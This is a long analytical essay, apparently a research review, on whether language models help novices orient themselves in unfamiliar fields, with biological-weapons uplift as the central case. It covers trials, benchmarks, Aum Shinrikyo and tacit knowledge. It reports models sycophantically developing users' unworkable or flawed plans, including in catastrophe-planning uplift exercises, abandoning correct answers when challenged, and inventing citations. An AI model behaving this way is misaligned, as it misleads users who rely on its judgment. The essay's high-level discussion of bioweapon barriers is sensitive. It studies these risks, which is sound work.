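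An earlier experiment by Stadler and co-authors (2024) had a similar result. According to *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, participants who did research with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but the search engine users seemed to go into the subject more deeply.

*ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* reports a randomized trial of what people remember. In a surprise test after 45 days, those who had studied with ChatGPT got 57.5% of the answers right, compared with 68.5% for those who had used traditional methods. The gap was 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But the trial compared ChatGPT with ordinary studying, not web search. Forgetting also matters less to a person who can ask the model again, though he can't do that for something that never came up.

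Some studies find that models do not make learning worse. Divekar, Guerra and Gonzalez (2025) compared learning from models with learning from search engines, had two outside experts grade the essays, and found no difference in learning. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) from 2025. All four associated the use of language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge.

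In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis of randomized trials, students with personalized learning aids based on language models scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on theoretical knowledge than students without them (12 studies, 955 participants; 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). Results varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find scores anywhere from 0.81 standard deviations lower to 1.88 higher. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

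Students on a course also have a syllabus, so a teacher has already decided what they need to know. A model might teach a syllabus very well and still be unreliable at drawing one up for someone who has no teacher.

### Encouraging unworkable ideas

A novice who brings a bad idea to a model may come away more confident in it. If the man suggests flattening his wavy film with a warm iron, a good model will tell him not to, but a sycophantic one will go along with the idea and discuss how hot the iron should be.

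The experts who tested Mythos Preview saw something similar. They found that it seldom challenged flawed assumptions, and that it tended to elaborate on the user's proposals and to choose complicated designs over simple ones. It also stated speculation as confidently as established fact. One evaluator wrote that it had suggested incorrect technical solutions "which would actually guarantee failure".

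Anthropic also gave ten biologists with doctoral-level training up to 16 hours to write a plan for a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They independently noted cases in which a participant proposed an unworkable concept and the model developed it without questioning the premise.

Taylor's librarians did the opposite by working backwards from a visitor's question to what he needed. A model that only extends the user's idea gives him a detailed plan but leaves him no better oriented than before. A novice will presumably bring more bad ideas than these biologists did.

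Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that access to models was associated with more corrections of major errors. The tasks may explain the difference. Most of the study's questions had a correct answer set by someone else, so participants had no ideas of their own for the model to overpraise.

Anthropic's testers found similar faults in Mythos 5 two months later. The model often identified scientific flaws in a request but carried it out without recommending that the user reconsider. The problem seems to be less a lack of knowledge than a failure to raise objections, so better training might correct it. One outside panel thought Mythos 5 was more realistic and self-critical than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic still concluded that the model "tends to extend whatever framing the user supplies rather than challenging it". Five three-person teams used it to write plans for a catastrophe, and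 graders found critical gaps in every plan.

The problem persisted in November 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's finding that the model "exhibits subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant. In one exercise, no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

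These results are hard to read as a trend because Anthropic changed the tasks and teams between models. The exercises also tended to require original plans, and producing those is harder than telling a beginner what is already known. Testers consistently praised the models for summarizing and combining published research.

Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 poorly calibrated about the relative importance of the technical details it raised. This weakness does bear directly on orientation, because a beginner needs to know which details matter most. If a reply about old film gives the fumes the same weight as the color of the storage box, the man may ignore both.

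### Whether a rough map is enough

Defenders of the orientation argument can reply that an overview only has to give the novice terms to search for, even if it is incomplete or partly wrong. If the man learns the term "vinegar syndrome" from a reply that doesn't mention the fumes, he can look it up and find a storage guide that covers them properly.

*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes "hybrid search", in which a student uses AI to clarify a problem and generate keywords, then checks and revises the AI's answer with a search engine. It also warns that students may skip browsing and verification because AI answers are convenient.

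In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary web browsing and found patterns consistent with an association between using language models and greater individual exploration. But curious people may be more likely to use models, so the models may not have caused the exploration.

A rough overview can be useful despite its omissions, provided the novice goes on to use it to search further. It helps little if the key term is wrong, since a novice who has learned to call the problem "mildew" will search for the wrong thing. It also does not prevent false assurance. Melumad and Yun's participants had live links beside their summaries and still reported shallower knowledge.

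An overview also has to be much more accurate for someone who plans to carry out a procedure than for someone who only wants to read about it. In another of Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctoral-level training wrote a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two critical failures.

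The newest of the three models did best, and its users did significantly better than a group with only the internet. But Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor. The smaller differences may mean little, because each model had 10 to 12 users and some of them had different deadlines.

The effect of reducing errors depends on how well the user can find and fix them. Suppose a plan contains *k* fatal errors and the user has a probability *d* of finding and fixing each one. If these chances are independent, he fixes them all with probability *dᵏ*. The values of *d* in this table are invented.

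| Chance of fixing each error | 6 errors | 4 errors | 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 6% | 25% |
| 80% | 26% | 41% | 64% |
| 95% | 74% | 81% | 90% |

Cutting the errors from six to two multiplies the weakest user's chance of success by 16, but the strongest user's by only about 1.2. So if models keep improving, people who can't judge advice may benefit more than people who can, because they will need to judge less of it. But the table probably overstates the novice's chances, because the errors left in a better plan are likely to be subtle, and he would be less likely to find each one.

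Models seem to be making fewer mistakes of some kinds. Testers found Mythos 5's citations more accurate than those of earlier models, although it still invented some citations. Joe Torres, who helped run a laboratory trial in which novices used models from 2025, told The Economist that newer models appeared less likely to give plausible but wrong answers like those that had misled his participants.

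The strongest evidence that people can benefit from advice outside their specialty comes from a defensive exercise with Mythos 5. Anthropic asked six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

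If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's paradox always held, bad advice should have hurt the generalists most. But there were only six teams, and each generalist had a doctorate in a related field and a partner who knew how to get good answers from the model.

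## How much skill it takes to question a language model

The skeptics' other objection to premise 4 is that a person who doesn't know what to type into a search engine may not know what to type into a chatbot either. A model may be able to give an excellent account of old film, but the man with the sour-smelling home movies has to ask for it. If good questions require knowledge of film, he is stuck again, because he needs the orientation he went to the model to get.

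Taken strictly, this regress would also prevent anyone from learning from a teacher. It ends once a beginner can ask one useful question without knowing the subject. Defenders of the orientation argument think beginners can do this with a language model, because a prompt need only state the goal, while a search query has to contain the right term. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) calls the simplest case "unknown-item search", in which a user describes something to find out its name, and gives the example "What is a term for when the world is getting hotter?"

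Search engines can now answer that question too, so the difference between them and language models is one of degree. The difference is larger when a goal has several parts, such as "I want to show my father's old films at Christmas". A search engine looks for pages that resemble that sentence, and few do. A model can treat it as a description of a problem, which is what Belkin and colleagues wanted from retrieval systems in 1982.

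But stating the goal is often not enough. Suppose the man thinks everything in an attic smells a bit sour, so he mentions the films, the projector and Christmas, but not the smell. The reply may then be about projector bulbs, even though everything he typed is true. Without knowing anything about film, he can state his goal but can't tell which facts about his reels affect the answer.

If a novice leaves out facts the model needs, the model can make up for this by asking for them, provided he then answers. Suppose a good reply depends on three facts. The novice volunteers each fact with probability *p*, the model asks about each missing fact with probability *a*, and the novice answers each question with probability *r*. If these chances are independent, the model gets all three facts with probability (*p* + (1 − *p*)*ar*)³. The table uses invented values, with *p* at 60% for the novice and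 90% for an expert.

| What happens in the conversation | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks nothing | 22% | 73% |
| It asks about half the missing facts, and the user answers 90% of the questions | 47% | 84% |
| It asks about 90% of them, and the user answers 90% | 79% | 94% |
| It asks about 90% of them, and the user answers 10% | 26% | 75% |

Without clarifying questions from the model, the expert is more than three times as likely as the novice to get a fully informed reply. Good clarifying questions remove most of that advantage, but only if the user answers them.

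### People with symptoms to describe

Medicine is a good place to test this, because patients can describe their symptoms without knowing which ones matter. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and co-authors had about 1,300 members of the public act out medical scenarios, some with a model's help and some without. According to a summary in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), the models identified the condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the written scenarios directly. When people relayed the same scenarios in conversation, the figure was 34.5%. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) adds that the people with models did no better than those without.

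Both summaries attribute most of the gap to what the participants told the models. Breda and colleagues describe this information as incomplete or misrepresented. The participants had read the relevant facts in their scenarios, so they must have left out or garbled some of them. Some of the gap may also have arisen at the end of the conversation, if a model listed several conditions and the participant picked the wrong one.

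Bean's study is the strongest evidence for the regress because its participants had to decide what to mention, as someone with a project of his own would. Zhang and colleagues' novices also scored below models working alone on many benchmarks, but they could paste in questions that already contained every relevant detail.

The result may not apply directly to other subjects, for two reasons. People acting out an illness have no pain to remind them of details they forgot to mention, and they lose nothing if the answer is wrong. Many web pages also explain common symptoms to the public, so people without models had more help than they would in a specialized field. A model might therefore be useful in a field with few such pages even if it adds nothing for common symptoms.

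People with some training seem to get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model got 77.5% of their top diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis, while none of the others did, despite knowing a good deal of medicine.

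The trial had 68 participants and used different cases from Bean's, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from training. Its results and the larger gains for biologists in OpenAI's trial both fit Chan and colleagues' suggestion that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, though refusals made OpenAI's comparison harder to interpret.

### Whether newer models get the missing facts

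The models in Bean's trial were far behind those of late 2026. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with simulated users instead of people. In the health conversations, a language model played patients with different personalities but the same medical facts. One patient was a private novice in a hurry, and another was well informed and forthcoming. The researchers scored each conversation from 0 to 100 by how much of a list of relevant medical questions it covered.

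All 20 models covered more with the informed patient than with the novice, by 7 points on average and by 9 for GPT-6 Astra. In one case with a Claude Opus model, the informed patient volunteered examination findings, blood tests and a scan that the novice never disclosed, and coverage rose from 55 to 90.

The 7-point difference is not directly comparable to the 60-point drop in Bean's trial, because covering a checklist is different from making a correct diagnosis. The novice was secretive and short of time, so ignorance accounts for only part of the difference. Simulated patients may also behave differently from real ones.

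GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 for meeting the needs that patients expressed in these conversations, but only 41.0 for covering the relevant questions. Deng and colleagues conclude that a model can respond well to explicit requests and still gather too little information. Greater general ability also doesn't seem to guarantee that a model asks good questions. MiniMax M3 had the lowest average task performance across subjects but the highest coverage in health, at 62.3, compared with 59.0 for GPT-6 Astra.

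In a more structured task, the best models do identify what is missing. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models reports of patient-safety incidents and a command for requesting further facts. On 1,362 cases with a fact missing, the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI produced about one question per case, the right number. Several others often produced none. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, produced four or more questions in most cases and recovered very few of the missing facts.

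Noticing an empty field in a report is probably easier than noticing that a patient hasn't mentioned something. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested how models advised people who revealed their symptoms in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the replies did so as their main message. The models had been given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, which may have discouraged questions.

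Replies that weren't counted in the low figure could still contain questions. When someone typed only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5 told them to sit down, gave a long list of emergency signs, explained the common causes and finally asked whether the room was spinning. Hua and colleagues objected that a dizzy person would have trouble finding the question.

The facts that matter most may also be ones the user doesn't have yet. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one type of information at a time from written medical cases. Removing laboratory results lowered a model's diagnostic accuracy by 19.8 percentage points and removing scans lowered it by 16.6, but removing symptoms lowered it by only 7.2. A patient who describes every symptom perfectly may still lack the test result needed for a diagnosis, and the most useful thing a model can do for him is tell him what to measure.

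### The gulf of envisioning

In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) explain why it is hard to turn a goal into a good prompt. They build on the work of Donald Norman, a psychologist who described two "gulfs" between people and machines. In the gulf of execution, a person knows what he wants but can't work out how to make the machine do it. In the gulf of evaluation, he can't tell what the machine has done. Language models nearly remove the first gulf because people can type what they want in plain words. But Subramonyam and colleagues argue that a new gulf, the gulf of envisioning, appears earlier, when people have to imagine what to ask for and what a good answer would look like.

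"Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning" divides the gulf into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how the task should be done, and therefore not knowing what to request. The instruction gap is not knowing how to phrase the request so that the model understands it. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the result.

Their example is a toast for a friend's retirement party. A user can type only "write a toast", which takes little effort and will probably produce something adequate but generic. Or he can first think about the audience, the length and the jokes, and put all this in the prompt. Most people choose the easy way. But someone who hasn't thought about what makes a good toast can't easily tell whether the model could do better. He may also become attached to the first draft and make only small changes to it.

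The man with the films could avoid the capability gap by stating his goal and letting the model plan how to save them. But this would widen the intentionality gap, because he would get a plan without knowing what it should include. The difference between prompts and search queries therefore makes it easier to ask a question than to judge the answer.

This is a theory about how people think. Subramonyam and colleagues support it with earlier psychology and an analysis of existing software, but they don't measure how often people encounter each gap. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge. Better models should help most with the instruction gap, since they depend less on exact wording.

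Early studies found that people had difficulty writing prompts. In *Sparks* (2021), participants who used a language model to get ideas for science writing didn't know which prompts would work. Many were more comfortable with web search, but only because they had done so much of it. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reported that people who weren't AI specialists tried to design prompts and failed. But designing a prompt to control how a system behaves is harder than asking a question, and both studies predate the models people use now. People have also had more practice. In the rheumatology trial, 95.6% of the medical students had used language models before.

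People who are familiar with chatbots can still have trouble questioning them about a subject they don't know. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) studied people who could consult an AI assistant while taking a test. Novices asked it more questions than experts did, which is some evidence against the idea that beginners don't ask. Experts mostly used it to check their own answers, and were more likely to notice when it made something up. According to the study, a system that infers expertise from wording may misclassify novices' queries as experts' and then give novices short replies full of jargon.

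### Asking the model what to ask

A novice who doesn't know what to ask a language model can simply type "What should I be asking?" The same question works for film, brickwork and tax returns, so a person has to learn it only once. If the answers are good, the novice needs no further skill to find the right questions.

The first prompt gives the man a list of topics, such as the condition of the film and where to have it scanned, which is more useful to someone who has overlooked part of the problem. A close variant, "Ask me whatever you need to know before you answer", leads to questions, which might include whether the reels smell of vinegar. This helps more when someone has left out a fact. He could use both prompts if it occurs to him that something is missing.

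The best evidence about lists comes from Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. They randomly assigned 802 American adults to prepare for a doctor's appointment with either an ordinary chatbot or an agent that collected background and built a list of questions for the doctor. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their hidden instructions.

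Afterwards, 81.4% of those who used the agent felt confident that they knew what to ask, compared with 67.1% of those who used the ordinary chatbot. Clinicians who didn't know which system had produced a conversation judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the agent's completed sessions and 50.6% of the chatbot's. So an instruction of this kind helps, but about a third of the agent's completed sessions were still not judged comprehensive.

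The patients' ratings didn't correlate significantly with the clinicians'. So a person who feels sure he knows what to ask may be no better prepared than someone who feels unsure. Only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey, and nobody observed what the patients went on to ask. The study also had no group that prepared with a search engine. The hidden instructions were far more detailed than the single sentence a novice would type, so they probably worked better.

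Breda and colleagues tested interviews on a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the others questioned the user before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers compared each chatbot's suggestions with the diagnosis users reported getting from a clinician, if they had one.

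The chatbots that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Two of them followed a list of topics from medical training, and their suggestions included the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time. Two others chose their own questions, and their suggestions included it 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The model could apparently choose useful questions without a doctor's list. This is good evidence that a model can make up for what a layperson leaves out, though some of the reported diagnoses may be wrong and most users never reported one.

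Telling a model to ask questions hasn't always worked. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment, MediQ, in which models told to ask follow-up questions became worse at diagnosis. The models were older, and unlike Breda and colleagues' agents, they may not have had a set number of turns for questions. Vague questions could also explain the result, since Li, Wu and Meng found that such instructions often lead to them. A novice who gives a current chatbot this instruction will probably do better than the 2024 result suggests, but how much better is uncertain.

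People also have to notice a model's questions. Sayres and colleagues built a chatbot that asks for context and tried it on people with health concerns of their own. An early version asked questions for several turns before answering, and all ten participants answered at least one. One of them liked not having to "figure out the level of information that I need to give". The next version gave long answers with questions scattered among them. Only one participant in ten replied to any, and another thought they were rhetorical. The last row of the table above represents this situation, in which good questions mostly go unanswered.

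The team then moved the answers into a separate column. In a study with 130 people, the redesigned chatbot asked at least one question in about 96% of its first replies, while an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash asked none in 90% of its own. Participants found the redesigned version more helpful and relevant, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The study did not measure whether the answers were more accurate.

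A model's questions may also change how people approach a subject. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) found that 17% to 28% of the questions models asked in four collections of conversations brought out gaps in knowledge, assumptions or alternatives. Users' next messages tended to be more exploratory after these questions. The questions may have encouraged exploration, or models may ask them more often when a user is already exploring.

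A novice who challenges an answer can make it worse. In one of the financial conversations in *PersonaChatBench*, a simulated client objected to GPT-6 Astra's recommendation without offering any new facts. The model withdrew the recommendation, and its score fell from 64.8 to 53.4. Of the 17 models that started with the answer the graders preferred on that question, 16 abandoned it after the challenge. This was a single question, and Deng and colleagues note that the alternatives weren't necessarily wrong. Still, someone who knows the subject can object for a good reason and recognize a good reply, while a novice who asks "Are you sure?" may lead the model to abandon the right answer.

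### What is left of the skill of searching

Even when a model supplies the terms and the questions, someone has to judge the sources, read the original papers, notice when methods conflict or are out of date, and decide when to stop. Suppose the man reads in one guide that he should tape his film cans shut, and in a newer one that he should let air into them. He has to notice the conflict, find out which guide is newer and understand why the advice changed. If he reads only a model's summary, he may never learn about the conflict.

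The RAND team that did well without a background in biology was made up of professional researchers, and a chatbot can't quickly teach a beginner to read the way they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, found that difficulty in getting accurate, task-specific answers limited how useful models were to novices. That difficulty may have come from the models as much as from the novices' questions.

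Research agents could take over some of this work. A novice gives the agent a goal, and it writes its own queries, opens pages, follows references and reports back. It can keep trying different search terms, and it can read more papers in an hour than a novice could in a month. If it does this well, the novice doesn't need to be good at searching but still has to judge the report.

*Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* broke a literature review into separate tasks and compared three modes of GPT-5, a 2025 model, with human researchers. Agent mode can operate a web browser, as can Deep Research, a research agent. The table gives each mode's sensitivity, the share of the human researchers' choices that the model also made.

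| Task | Auto | Agent | Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary searches | 3% | 10% | 3% |
| Developing the research question | 43% | 71% | 83% |
| Search strategy | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Selecting articles by title and abstract | 0% | 86% | 25% |
| Selecting articles by full text | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Deep Research came close to the humans in working out what to ask, but did much worse at deciding how to search for it. No mode was reliable at both stages of selecting articles. When screening titles and abstracts, Auto rejected every article the humans had kept, yet its overall accuracy was 98% because nearly all the articles were irrelevant.

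The low figures for search strategy do not necessarily mean that the model chose badly, because the study measured only its agreement with the human researchers. The library studies that Bates collected showed that human searchers also disagree with each other. A systematic review has to find nearly every relevant article, whereas a beginner may need only a few good ones, and models working alone found those in Zhang and colleagues' long virology task.

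The study gives little reason to trust an agent to decide when a search is complete, which was also the weak point of Levy and colleagues' small model. A novice can't easily tell when it has stopped too early, because a report that cites 30 papers looks much the same whether or not it has missed the important one. But GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer agents may do considerably better.

Better searching does not supply facts that the user leaves out. An agent can read everything archivists have published about acetate film, but it can't smell the reels in a user's attic. A thorough report on old home movies would probably include advice to check the reels for a vinegar smell, but there would be no reason to include that advice in a report on replacing a projector bulb.

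## Whether missing knowledge is what stopped past weapons efforts

Premise 5 is that missing orientation is one of the main things stopping novices who would otherwise build a biological weapon. Nobody can test this by experiment, so both sides argue from the few groups that have tried to build one. They argue most about Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people. The cult had also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but it never made anyone ill with them, as Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) point out in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*.

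The cult failed despite ample funding. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, it recruited scientists, could draw on hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, and had a well-equipped laboratory and an extensive scientific library.

### The virologist and the toxin

Sandbrink suggests that the cult may have failed because its lead scientist, Seiichi Endo, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it makes. When Sandbrink tried ChatGPT in June 2023, it readily explained why the difference matters. He doesn't give his prompt, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT raised the point unasked or answered a question Endo would not have thought to ask.

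If the account is right, Endo did not know that he was missing anything. Any textbook in the cult's library would have explained the difference, but he had no reason to look it up, just as the homeowner with the white crust on her cellar wall had no reason to read about drains.

Sandbrink's other example is Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist who specialized in food production and was al-Qaeda's lead scientist for biological weapons. Sandbrink suggests that a language model might have taught Ahmed about the parts of the subject outside his specialty, but doesn't show that ignorance of those parts held Ahmed back.

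Both men had scientific training, and Endo had a doctorate and ample access to the literature. His case is good evidence against the skeptics' claim that anyone can use public information, since even he apparently couldn't. But it also complicates the orientation argument, because if a virologist can miss something so basic, then either the gap isn't limited to novices or a virologist counts as a novice.

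Defenders can take the second option. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a long study of the cult, noted that Endo was a virologist and not a bacteriologist, so he was arguably a novice in the field he worked in. That is a fair reply, but the argument is then about scientists working outside their specialties, and we can't infer much about a philosophy graduate from what would help them.

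There is no clear historical case of a complete beginner who gave up for lack of orientation. This isn't strong evidence against premise 5, because most people who quit after a week of confused reading would have left no record.

### What else went wrong

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with key members of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, concludes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult's failure was "over determined", meaning that it had several problems, any one of which would probably have been enough to make it fail.

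Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a suitable organism. If so, a chatbot that corrected Endo's misunderstanding about the toxin would have changed nothing, because the cult had no toxin. Two members said that in a later effort the team knew its material was harmless and planned to alter it. Bleek thinks they almost certainly couldn't have done that, but they knew what they needed to learn. Sandbrink adds that Endo had relevant published protocols and still couldn't make the work succeed. He thinks an AI assistant might have helped with that too, but by coaching Endo, who already knew what he was trying to do.

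The cult also used its product despite plain evidence that it didn't work. One member fell into a vat of it and nearly drowned but showed no signs of poisoning, and mice were unaffected too. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's finding that leaders often exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. A novice can discover bad advice by trying it, but only if he is willing to accept that it failed, and people who want to impress a guru may not be.

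The police were lax, but their attention several times frightened the cult into shelving its programs. Danzig also stressed manual experience, saying that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

The cult's success with sarin makes this last point more convincing. The same leaders, with the same money and the same fear of the police, made a working chemical weapon, so bad organization can't fully explain the biological failure. The comparison is imperfect because the two efforts needed different specialists and equipment, but it suggests that the difficulty of working with living things was a large part of the problem.

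### Secrecy and loyalty

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the George Mason professor who doubts that novices can judge a model's advice, has made the fullest case that organization matters more than information. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside a program, and she expanded the argument in a 2014 book with the same main title. Sandbrink cites the book for his account of Endo's mistake, so the two disagree more about how much the mistake mattered than about what happened.

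A secret program has to divide its staff so that nobody knows too much. A scientist who is stuck may not know that somebody down the corridor has solved the problem. Leaders also choose people they trust over people who know the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that South Africa's program at one point had a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Aum lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention.

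Even programs with skilled staff learned slowly. A Soviet facility founded in the 1970s hired leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn the weapons work although experienced colleagues taught them. American veterans of a program that had started from nothing said they had needed about two decades.

Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) admired the book in their review, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, but one of them, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, complained that it never defines success. A state program could fail for years to produce what its generals wanted and still have made something very dangerous. He cited a 1979 accidental release from a Soviet facility that might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing the other way. The decades that governments spent may therefore overstate how long a less demanding group would need.

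Language models might also weaken the barrier that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Sandbrink notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programs. A person working alone with a model has no teammates to keep secrets from and no rivals to mislead him about their progress. But he also has no colleagues to learn from, and teams collectively held much of the knowledge of the veterans she studied.

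### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into kinds, and Revill and Jefferson applied his division to biological weapons. People in this debate often treat the kinds as one. Weak tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has bothered, wanted or managed to do so. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body learns by practice. Communal tacit knowledge arises when people with different expertise work together, and none of them has all of it.

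The man with his father's sour-smelling home movies could run into all three if he tried to restore the films himself.

| Kind | An example from film restoration | What orientation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A trick for unrolling a stuck reel that archivists tell each other but leave out of the manuals | Supply the trick, if it appears in some text or a model can work it out |
| Somatic | Feeling how much tension a brittle film will take | Tell him that he needs to practice, and on what |
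| Communal | A chemist, a conservator and a scanner operator who have learned to plan a job together | Tell him which kinds of expertise the job needs, and supply some of each |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells a story that shows how the kinds of knowledge mix. During the Cold War, physicists measured the quality of sapphire by hanging it from a greased thread. Soviet results were so much better than Western ones that Western scientists suspected the Soviets of inventing them. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visitor from there showed a British laboratory how his colleagues had greased the thread with oil from their own skin, by running it behind an ear or under the nose. The British then needed about a year to match the Soviet results.

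The trick fits in one sentence, so it was weak tacit knowledge. It was also an unknown unknown for the British, who would hardly have thought to ask whose grease to use. They could have learned it from a model only if somebody had written it down. Knowing the trick didn't save them the year of practice, but they did learn from it that the practice was worth doing. That may be an underrated benefit of orientation, because people give up sooner on a result they don't believe in.

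Sandbrink expected AI assistants to do little to help people acquire somatic knowledge, but to lower the barriers posed by weak and communal knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that general-purpose models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using models to study experts' decisions and put into words what the experts leave unsaid. This requires a record of the decisions, which exists only for some jobs.

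Developers have tested for tacit knowledge, but with written questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished multiple-choice test of things people normally learn by knowing others in the field or by trying a procedure. All the models tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among biologists with doctorates, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. These results are decent evidence that models had learned a good deal of weak tacit knowledge by 2025. They can't be evidence about somatic tacit knowledge, because multiple-choice questions can't test it.

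### How long it takes to learn to pipette

Some biologists argue that the somatic barrier is low anyway. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on its scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. They object to treating everything from holding a pipette to diagnosing a baffling failure as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a protocol in order or spot a common fault in weeks to months. By their estimate, learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

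They accept that the most advanced skills are real barriers, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which a great many people have. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems.

Skeptics use some of the same evidence. Jefferson and colleagues describe amateurs in Manchester who found that "there is a bit of an art to pipetting", which the more experienced members of the group had needed weeks to learn. Jia and colleagues also say that learning it without supervision takes weeks. The two sides agree on the time needed but disagree about whether a few weeks is long. It may be for a hobbyist, but it probably isn't for someone set on mass murder.

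The iGEM figure is less convincing. Jefferson and colleagues point out that the teams get a lot of help from senior faculty, and that students trained in biology tend to do the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because the project's schedule was "not enough to learn the basics needed for the lab". Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, not from reading. Most of the graduates that Jia and colleagues count had such mentors.

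An attacker could find mentors too, by enrolling in a course. But the course would also teach him the field's vocabulary, how it divides up its problems and what to read. If a course can easily fix his inexperience, it can also easily fix most of his disorientation, and a model adds less. The orientation argument therefore applies only to people who can learn the manual skills but can't or won't get the overview of the field that normally comes with them. Such people may exist, for instance among those who practice alone at home, but they are a narrower group than "novices".

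The larger disagreement is about whether the simplest route avoids the need for expert judgment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has a reason to distrust experts who call something easy. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could do his old job, and he said of course. When she had him go through the job stage by stage, he thought of something else they would have to know at each stage, and he ended by admitting that it wasn't so simple. American veterans did the same. When experts estimate how hard something is, they leave out the knowledge they have stopped noticing. But her witnesses were describing state programs, with the demanding standards that Hymans complained about. A public demonstration would settle the disagreement, but it would be dangerous.

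Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, dispute the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier, using a case from outside biology. A Norwegian ultranationalist taught himself to carry out complex chemical syntheses and built a working bomb without an apprenticeship. They cite his case as part of their evidence that models can put into words what such a project needs. They also asked three models from 2024 about a virology task and judged the guidance accurate.

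The Norwegian case refutes the claim that nobody can learn dangerous technical work alone. But it happened years before chatbots, so it also shows that a determined man could work out what to learn without one. The case involved chemistry, where Danzig thought a recipe helped more. Experts asked the questions in the dialogues with models, a weakness that critics noticed in 2023.

### Orientation as one factor in a product

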